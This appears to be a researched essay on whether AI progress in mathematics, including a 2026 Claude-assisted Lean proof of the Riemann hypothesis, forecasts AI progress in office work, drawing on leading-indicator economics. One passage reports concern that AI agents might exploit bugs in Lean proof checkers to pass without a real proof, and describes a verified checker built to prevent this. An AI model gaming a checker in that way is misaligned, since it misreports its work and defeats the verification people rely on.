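# Is AI progress in mathematics a leading indicator for white-collar work?

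## The question, and what makes something a leading indicator

Artificial intelligence (AI) quickly became much better at mathematics. In July 2025 the best systems could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that he worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. AI also improved at white-collar work, meaning paid work that people do mainly with information, such as law, accounting, design, management and programming, but it improved later there and has further to go. A leading indicator is a measure that regularly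 moves before something else does, by a fairly stable interval, so that people can use it to forecast. Progress in mathematics is a leading indicator for white-collar work if it shows what will happen there, and roughly when.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, illustrated the difficulty with a joke on March 8, 2025, which the newsletter thezvi reprints. He imagined a person who expects AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but expects no "LLM-powered Siri" from Apple until 2027. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, and Siri is the voice assistant on Apple's phones.) The two beliefs looked absurd together, because mathematicians had failed at the proof for more than 160 years, while an assistant mostly has to find messages and set reminders. The imaginary person turned out to be right about the proof but wrong about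 Siri by three and a half months. AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reports that Apple released the overhaul on September 14, 2026, and HotHardware's *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate* credits a partnership with Google for much of the improvement.

Siri's lateness only partly reflects the limits of AI, though. Companies had sold far more fluent chatbots for years before Apple replaced Siri, so much of the delay came from Apple itself and from the difficulty of building a dependable product that reads people's mail. AI's everyday usefulness can lag behind its progress in mathematics because the models lack the necessary abilities or because people haven't yet managed to put those abilities to use.

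### What economists ask of a leading indicator

The idea of a leading indicator comes from the study of business cycles, the alternation of expansion and recession. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled the first modern list of cyclical indicators in the 1930s, and economists have since settled on tests for adding a series to the list. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* of the Conference Board, the research organisation that took over the official US indexes in 1995, gives six. The series must rise and fall with the economy, its lead must be consistent from one cycle to the next, and its timing must make economic sense. Statisticians must also collect the data reliably and publish them promptly, and the data must not jump around too much from month to month.

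Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, describes how economists turned these tests into scores. They scored timing mainly by calculating how likely chance alone was to produce an equally good record. They deducted points for extra movements that matched no turn in the economy, because these false signals mislead forecasters. The economic reason behind a series was harder to score, and Zarnowitz calls this scoring "inevitably subjective".

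Forecasters also require an indicator to work on data that nobody used to find the relation. Anyone who checks hundreds of series against a dozen recessions will find a few that line up by accident, and forecasters can identify these only by checking later recessions.

The yield curve is a familiar example of a leading indicator. Governments normally pay more interest on a ten-year bond than on a three-month one, because lenders want compensation for locking their money away. Sometimes the short rate rises above the long one, which is called an inversion. *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator* (Estrella, 2005) estimated that the curve leads the American economy by about four to six quarters. It counted one false signal since 1950, before a slowdown in 1967 that never became an official recession. The curve can predict a downturn because investors who expect a weak economy also expect lower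 interest rates, and so accept a lower long rate now. In out-of-sample tests that Estrella and Frederic Mishkin published in 1998, no other indicator matched the curve at horizons beyond one quarter, and adding other indicators to it made the forecasts worse.

The yield curve then seems to have failed. It inverted at the end of October 2022, and Xie (2025), in *The bond market's favorite recession signal is on the fritz*, reported three years later that the American economy was still growing. The longest earlier wait between an inversion and a recession, since at least the late 1960s, had been 22 months. Campbell Harvey, the Duke University economist who first identified the curve's predictive power, said of its record that "eight out of nine is pretty good."

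One of the eight is also doubtful. The curve inverted in 2019 and a recession came in 2020, but it came with COVID-19, which bond traders cannot have foreseen. Kenan Institute's *This Reliable Economic Indicator Is Still Flashing Green* defends the signal, arguing that traders thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had already raised rates enough to stop growth. Econlib's *Lessons from a non recession* (2024) suggests the prediction was "dumb luck", and adds that an infallible indicator could not last, since the Federal Reserve would act on it and prevent the recession. In *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?* (2024), Harvey similarly tells Woods and Ma that people who see the inversion invest less and manage their risks, which makes a serious recession less likely.

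Economists pool indicators for this reason, but even pooled indicators can give false signals. The Conference Board lists thirteen occasions between 1959 and 2000 when its composite leading index, which combines ten series, fell for three months or more outside a recession, and four of these were false alarms. The index's lead before downturns ranged from 8 to 20 months.

AI progress in mathematics has no record comparable to the yield curve's, which is based on eight recessions over half a century. AI scores in mathematics and in office work cover only a few years, and both went up in that time. Two quantities that both go up will correlate even if nothing connects them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a single event, so it can't establish a regular lead. One better test would be whether a model's unusually large gains in mathematics are followed by unusually large gains in office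 work, after a similar interval each time.

The lag is the time between AI reaching a given level in mathematics and reaching a comparable level in another kind of work. A forecast needs a number for the lag, because the claim that office work will follow mathematics "eventually" can never be proved wrong, just as a recession will always follow a yield-curve inversion if there is no time limit. Mathematics might also be useful as one of several indicators without being good enough to use alone, which is how economists treat every indicator they have.

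### What mathematics might predict

Forecasts about white-collar work often shift between three different targets. The first is performance on work tasks, such as whether a model can draft a contract as well as a lawyer. The second is the automation of whole jobs, and the third is economic outcomes (output, wages and employment). AI progress in mathematics could be a good indicator of task performance but useless for predicting wages.

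AI can do well on tests of office work without having much effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a test OpenAI built from realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. GDPval scores had therefore given little guidance about the economy, even though office tasks are much closer to it than number theory is. Progress in mathematics would have been no better a guide, even if it had predicted GDPval scores perfectly.

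Part of the explanation is that the people who build such tests need to grade them quickly and often, so they favour tidy tasks with a clear end. The Epoch AI essay describes trials of early 2026 models on three untidy tasks from work at the organisation. Claude rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. It also wrote an article with so many small errors that the author preferred to start again. The worst results came from moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, which is mostly copying and pasting. One AI agent could not copy the text properly, and another copied the text but made up the footnotes. The essay gives even odds that AI will do each task at the first try by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. These are one person's impressions of three tasks and will soon be out of date, but they show that AI need not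 master tasks in order of how hard people find them.

The same author did not expect to be out of a job by 2029 even if all three forecasts came true. When AI takes over one part of a job, the person moves to the parts that remain. If a model can prepare good podcast questions, the scarce skill becomes asking good follow-up questions while the guest is talking. Forecasts that treat a job as one task will usually predict its automation too early.

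Even a correct forecast about jobs leaves the economic outcome uncertain. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI takes over eight of them without taking up anyone's time. One person can then do what five did before. The firm might employ a fifth as many people, sell five times as much, or do something in between. The outcome depends on customer demand, which no mathematics score measures.

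### Why mathematics might predict anything

A relation between mathematics and other work could have several causes, and they support different forecasts.

Skills learned in mathematics might transfer to other work. Training a model on mathematics could teach it to plan, keep track of a long argument and notice its own mistakes, which would also help it draft a contract. In that case, work on mathematics would directly produce progress elsewhere.

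Or both might depend on the same general progress. Larger models, more computing power and better training methods can raise scores in mathematics and accounting together, even if neither helps the other. A relation that comes from a shared cause is useful for forecasting while it lasts. Estrella offers a simple explanation of this kind for the yield curve, in which a central bank that tightens monetary policy both slows the economy and flattens the curve. But a change in the shared cause can change the relation, and some of the models that forecast output growth from the curve appear to break around 1979–80. Similarly, if a company put special effort into mathematics alone, its mathematics scores would rise with no corresponding rise in anything else.

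The remaining possibility is that progress in mathematics leads to progress in office work by speeding up AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about advanced AI, argued after the Riemann proof that its methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted in thezvi). Understanding AI, a newsletter on the technology, also finds the proof similar to the mathematical optimisation that goes into better models, but stresses that nobody knows whether it foreshadows faster progress. If the link holds, a model that is good at mathematics might help to build a successor that can do office work, even if it can't do that work itself. The lag would then depend on how fast AI companies turn mathematical ability into better models, and office work could change little for a while and then a great deal.

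These causes can operate together, and we can't separate them using the Riemann proof alone. Litt's remarks from July 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), show why. He thought an AI proof of the hypothesis was "obviously not" on the horizon. He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles to good autonomous research in mathematics, and observed that many of the same obstacles keep AI from doing many jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose a bet, made at 3:1 odds, that AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best of 2025 by 2030. The proof came in November.

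If AI succeeded in mathematics by overcoming those obstacles, it should soon be able to do other jobs too. But AI companies may have found a way to do mathematics without overcoming them, in which case the proof is poor evidence about jobs. Understanding AI also takes this possibility seriously, and gives the hypothetical example of models that can solve the toughest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. Alpöge's involvement further weakens the inference. According to Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* (2026), he helped to develop the strategy and guided the search, so a person supplied some of the long-term planning that Litt had in mind.

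### Kinds of problem, formal proof and training

"Progress in mathematics" can mean progress on three kinds of problem, which differ greatly in significance. Contest problems have known solutions and are designed to take a few hours. Daniel Litt estimated that Olympiad problems take an average of an hour and a half each, while good research takes months or years. Closed-answer research problems require specialist knowledge but have a definite answer, such as a number, which the problem's writer already knows and a program can compare with the model's answer. Open problems are those nobody had solved when the AI system received them. The research group Epoch AI has built a test from such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it introduces in *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. A model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, but there is also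 no answer key, so somebody has to check the solution itself.

Formal proof makes that checking mechanical. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. For example, to prove that two even numbers, a = 2m and b = 2n, add up to an even number, the author must show that a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof supplies k = m + n, and the program verifies that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). Mathematicians ran several separate checking programs on the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and Understanding AI notes that it could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The AI still has to find the proof, and people still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

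Companies can also use automatic checks to train a model. Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are in both groups, so the answer is 47. The model writes eight attempts. Three end in 47, and five end in 53 because they count the shared numbers twice. A program compares each result with 47 and rewards the three correct ones, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like those more likely and the others less likely. The company repeats this over many problems, and nobody has to read the attempts. This is called training with checkable rewards, and it is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. If the program checks only the final answer, it also rewards attempts that reach 47 by bad reasoning. A formal proof avoids this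 problem because the program checks each step. A newsletter article has no single correct answer to check against, and Epoch AI counts writing among the "fuzzy tasks" on which companies find it hard even to measure improvement.

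## What AI has done in mathematics, and what those results measure

AI systems progressed through all three kinds of problem in sixteen months, starting with contests. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 announcement *FrontierMath*.

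AI next made progress on closed-answer research problems. Tier 4 is the hardest of the four tiers in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. By May 2026 the best score was 48%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

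The rise from 48% to 88% in a month overstates the models' progress, because Epoch changed the test in between. An audit had found small but critical errors in 42% of the problems in the original benchmark, so Epoch released a corrected version on June 12, with 43 problems in Tier 4. A model that solves a problem correctly still loses the point if the answer key is wrong. Epoch found that all scores were higher on the corrected set, although the ranking of models hardly changed. The 5% and 48% scores come from the original version, and the 88% and 97.6% scores come from the corrected one.

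### Open problems, from Erdős to the October release

OpenAI's first big claim about open problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems among the hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Three points can form a triangle with all three pairs at that distance, but the maximum becomes very hard to determine as the number of points grows. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and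 that related techniques led to solutions to other important problems within days.

In July, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. The counterexample fitted into a tweet, according to Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026). On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, which it had not yet released. They filled 249 pages and concerned problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Each came with a formal proof in Lean, but none had been peer reviewed.

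In September, AI contributed to work on one of the Millennium problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can stop giving sensible answers. On September 8, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, and hours later OpenAI announced a solution. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Lean played a major part in both projects. OpenAI's result dealt with a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett counts it as the first Millennium problem solved in 20 years, but in November Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still listed only the Poincaré conjecture as solved. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger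 result on November 20.

OpenAI's largest release came on October 6. Gans (2026), in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, counts 722 papers, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The totals probably differ because a release like this can include two papers on one theorem, or a paper that only supports another. Lean had checked only part of the release. Gans notes that mathematicians had already supplied the conjectures, so OpenAI's agents did not have to decide what was worth proving.

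All of these are announcements by AI companies or their employees, so mathematicians' own papers are a useful check. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did in August, while 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may not mention AI, or may have become more willing to mention it, but a rise this steep suggests that the models had become useful well outside the companies that built them.

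### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function, which is defined on complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many primes lie below a given number. For one million, his method gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. For one million, the error is 129 and the square root is 1,000.

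Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points can have some property by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most ten points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

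Alpöge's substitute was a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. He had seen two ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he steered the search towards a setting where the same trick might work for the primes. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. It suggested a length of √X for a sum over the first X numbers, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of a thousand. In his note, which thezvi reprints in part, Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and produced tens of such surprises. He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

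The work began from a competitor's result and took less than six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full hypothesis and keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

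Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the next day, certifies four things. The formal statement is the right one, since it comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed. Checks with two separate tools showed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Finally, several independent checkers accepted every step of the proof.

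In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) logged these checks as he ran them. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. Sutherland notes that the proof covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, one family of functions related to the zeta function.

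The checkers themselves might have had bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers that year, and that people began to worry an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. He responded with con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof, and it was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's file. Nobody has read the proof, but its correctness is now about as certain as that of any unread proof in mathematics.

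Understanding the proof will take longer. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge was joking, and has apologised, about the claim repeated by several outlets that a written version would fill 250,000 pages. Datta reports that one team has already compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. No journal had published a readable account by December. UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the problem because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI reports that it is too early to say whether this proof contains either.

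A human mathematician may have been close as well. Alessandro Masullo had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a proof for a wider family of functions. He expected to need another year, but his 940-page draft went online hours after Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, his former supervisor at Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His assessment looks generous, because readers using AI models found problems within about eight hours, and page 522 contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. Until Masullo proves those theorems, the draft cannot show that people were about to solve the problem anyway.

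In December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to pay Alpöge, according to its president, Martin Bridson, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Its rules, which he said date from "a pre-AI era," require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

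### How far the forecasts missed

Almost nobody expected the proof in 2026. In July, the expected date on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, was in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was still 2035. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Tao suggested "maybe 2050". The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, whether any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and they gave it a 10% chance. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window, putting the chance of a proof at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

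These misses differ in size. The superforecasters were not badly wrong, since they gave the result a 10% chance. A Metaculus date of 2035 leaves some chance of 2026, and thezvi points out that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so part of the error probably came from stale predictions. Tao's guess is harder to excuse in this way, since he knew the subject and made it after the October release. A few people got it right. One social-media user, writing in July, imagined the hypothesis being settled on November 21, but with so many people guessing, somebody was likely to guess close to the date.

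A hypothetical example shows how a surprise of this size should change expectations about law or accounting. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave a 10% chance that AI was advancing unexpectedly fast in everything, a 10% chance that it was doing so only in mathematics, and an 80% chance that it was doing neither. Suppose also that a proof in 2026 had a 20% chance in either of the first two cases and a 0.5% chance in the third. After the proof, by Bayes' rule, the probability of each of the first two cases rises to about 45%, and the probability of the third falls to 9%.

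This person should now take rapid progress in office work much more seriously. But the proof doesn't help them choose between the two fast views, which were equally likely at the start and still are. Someone who already thought mathematics was a special case will mostly become more confident of that. The numbers are invented, but the relative odds of the two views stay the same whenever the proof is equally likely under both, however surprising it was.

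Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than its earlier successes. Those, he says, left open whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign to watch for. This answers the worry that the milestone was picked after the fact, a worry economists also have about indicators fitted to old recessions. But people chose the Riemann hypothesis because they assumed that only a very general intelligence could prove it. The proof doesn't show that they were right, and people once assumed something similar about chess.

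Forecasters can also overreact. After the announcement, betting markets implied a chance of over 50% that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Thezvi, who is not an AI sceptic, thought the jump was too large.

### Who did the work, and how often AI fails

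The Riemann proof measures what Claude could do when working with Alpöge. He finished top of his class at Harvard, earned a doctorate at Princeton and told an interviewer after graduating that he dreamed of solving this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He also had an internal version of Claude unavailable to the public. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. An office worker with an ordinary subscription is in a very different position, and forecasts about office work have to allow for the difference.

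In August, Anthropic described a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude had found after someone asked it to attack the Riemann hypothesis. The result was worth publishing, but Claude could not prove the hypothesis on its own. Three months later there was a proof, and a better model, OpenAI's October results and Alpöge's guidance may all have contributed to it. Nothing published so far shows how much each one mattered.

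We know about that failure only because it had a useful by-product. Companies have little reason to announce the problems their models could not solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the famous results as an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics. Those results don't show how often AI solves the problems it attempts, which a forecaster also needs to know.

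*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether AI systems can solve open mathematical problems without human help. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 of its 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems each had one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

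OpenAI put the computing cost of the ten results it published in August at about $2,000, an average of $200 each. Astra had a larger budget than that for each problem in the Epoch test, and it still failed at 66 out of 68. If it had spent its full budget every time, each success would have cost about $10,000. Bloom's problems may be harder. But if the August figure leaves out failed attempts, it is the cost of a solution for someone who already knows which problems the model can solve, and employers don't know that about next week's work.

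The 3% is also too low as a measure of what AI can do, because it comes from one attempt at $300, and anyone who really wanted an answer would try again or spend more. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, counting solutions whether or not AI was involved. The advantage of the one-attempt test is that Epoch can repeat it on each new model with the same problems and budget, and it also records failures.

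### What happens when companies aim at mathematics

AI companies chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis deliberately. Howlett reports that several have made mathematics their top priority because they believe success in a subject with objective answers will persuade investors that they are on the path to superintelligence. One start-up, Math Inc., uses the slogan "Solve math, solve everything". Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, in the largest flotation in history. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it is false. He may well be right, but a company can choose its research with investors in mind even if it doesn't time its announcements for them.

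The companies also have financial ties to the tests. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI is the only buyer so far of access to the programs that check answers to Epoch's separate set of open problems. Epoch developed that set independently and uses the proceeds to expand it, but companies need programs like these to train models with checkable rewards.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relations tend to break down once people use them as a means of control. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Suppose a model's score in mathematics depends partly on general ability, which also helps with office work, and partly on special effort that its developer puts into mathematics, which doesn't. If the two vary independently, a forecaster who sees a surprising gain in mathematics should estimate the gain in general ability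 as

gain in mathematics × V(general) / (V(general) + V(special)),

where V is how much each part varies. When general ability accounts for four-fifths of the variation, an unexpected ten-point gain suggests that general ability rose by eight points. If companies then begin to compete over mathematics, and general ability comes to account for only a fifth, the same ten points suggest a rise of two. The model really is ten points better at mathematics in both cases, but the forecaster has learned much less about anything else.

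The yield curve faced less of this pressure, since bond traders were not trying to make it predict recessions. The emphasis on mathematics may already matter. In September, Epoch found that Astra led all models in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, though this one gap could have other causes. If the special effort on mathematics also improves the abilities needed for office work, the formula above would be too pessimistic.

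A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve or its solutions become public. The best models' scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months, so it can't measure further progress. Models still have plenty of room to improve on Epoch's Erdős benchmark. At the end of October, every model that Epoch had tested on it had training data that ended before anyone solved any of the problems. Later models' training data may include the solutions, so Epoch will have to find new problems, and forecasters will have to link the new scores to the old ones.

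## The case that mathematics previews other intellectual work

In early August 2026, about 40 people met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what mathematicians would do once AI had overtaken them. One was Drew Sutherland of MIT, who logged the checks of the Riemann proof three months later. He said AI companies focus on mathematics because "it's a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". He expected them to apply these systems to other fields, and said "maybe we're just the canaries in the coal mine". By that comparison, everyone else faces the same danger but has a little time to prepare. His remarks appear in the Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, which discloses that the newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI.

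Sutherland held a version of this view in 2024, before there was any proof to interpret. He said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's worries (quoted in Munchau, 2026, *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*).

On October 7, the day after OpenAI's largest release, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that mathematicians were the first significant group to feel the disruption of AI, and that nearly every knowledge worker would probably face the same "over the next year or so". (He set programmers aside because they had already embraced computers.) He expects workers to have to rethink their work, which is different from losing it. In his example, somebody decides what letter to write and to whom, ChatGPT writes it, and somebody decides to send it and takes responsibility. Gans thinks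 the same person will usually handle the first and last steps.

Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, former mathematics researchers who now work for OpenAI, explain why ability in mathematics might carry over to other fields. Their employer gains if people believe them. In OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, they say that a proof can take days or years of consistent thought and that a single mistake destroys it. A model that can produce a proof must therefore notice and repair its own mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* attributes this argument to Bubeck, who hopes the ability will transfer to other fields. He also said that OpenAI's training techniques "are very general" and that he expects the same progress "in all sciences", but he did not mention law, accounting or management.

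Together, these remarks suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research mathematics requires planning, error correction and long chains of reasoning.
2. The AI systems that now do it are general models, not theorem provers built for the purpose.
3. Other intellectual work requires the same abilities.
4. So AI's weaker performance in other work is a delay and not a barrier.

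None of these people states the whole argument, and Sutherland hedges his part with a "maybe".

### What the models had to do

The evidence for long chains of reasoning is good. When Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's 2025 Olympiad result, he compared tests by how long their problems take the best people. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints his figures, which rise about a thousandfold, from roughly 0.1 minutes for a test of school arithmetic to 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. Bubeck later said models could do thinking that would take a researcher several days to a week, though that is his impression and not a measurement.

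OpenAI's Olympiad model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which it could not solve. Wei told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that this was an early sign of a model knowing what it doesn't know. The evidence is a single problem, but an employer would value this ability highly, because an assistant who admits ignorance needs much less supervision than one who invents an answer.

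Ryu's own best-known result is less helpful to the argument because it depended on error correction, much of which he supplied himself. Before he joined OpenAI, he used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about a well-known optimisation method. He had failed to solve it in more than 40 hours without AI, and with ChatGPT he needed 12 hours over three evenings. He pointed out the model's mistakes and steered it towards approaches he thought were new.

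Newer models need less of this help, though they still make mistakes. According to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, OpenAI has retracted some of its October papers because of errors. (The same commentary repeats the mistaken page count for the Riemann proof, so its details need some caution.)

Planning is the weakest part of the premise. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture seems to have come from learned intuition and extensive computer search. Searching many candidates well doesn't require planning as far ahead as building a theory does. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a similar concession from Noam Brown, another OpenAI employee, about the company's model Astra: "We still haven’t solved math." He said Astra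 was not building new branches of the subject.

The Riemann proof is the best evidence of planning, since it required a long and unfamiliar construction, but Alpöge supplied part of the strategy.

### Were they general models?

Success in mathematics is evidence about office work only if the system is general. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics. AlphaGeometry could not draft a contract, for example. A year later DeepMind won gold with an advanced version of Gemini, its general model. OpenAI used a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English, without internet access or mathematical software.

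Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu said they chose general methods, hoping they would work outside mathematics. In an example that bears directly on office work, Hsu said the team had found ways to grade long answers that are partly right, or right but badly written, and that OpenAI was already applying them elsewhere. However, Wei's team is called MathGen, and he described the months before the contest as a "mad dash" to do well in it.

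General training methods can still produce a specialist. Law schools and medical schools both use lectures, practical cases and examinations, but lawyers are not trained to perform surgery. We can infer from the training method what a developer could teach a model, but we also need to know what the developer chose to teach it.

The clearest disclosure is about the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI (2026) states that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics, given a procedure for searching through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem in particular. The model found the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. This is about as much support as a company's description could give the argument, but "not trained specifically for mathematics" does not rule out training that favored mathematics.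 If a third of the model's practice problems came from mathematics and one in a thousand from accounting, OpenAI's description would still be accurate, and the model would be far better prepared for mathematics. The company has not published the real proportions.

OpenAI disclosed less about the ten August results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls Astra the company's next major model, which makes it a general product, but gives no details of Astra's training.

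Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 AI agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. After seeing a solution for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They switched to a model with more training when it became available. According to OpenAI's own account, they also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

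The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) across all the problems they attempted, which Willison calculates would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. They used about 130 billion of those tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would have cost $6.5 million.

Other fields could organise agents in the same way. A drug company might gladly pay millions to do so, but an accountant's client would not. The models may therefore be general while the conditions behind their most famous results remain rare, which would make ordinary work lag further behind mathematics.

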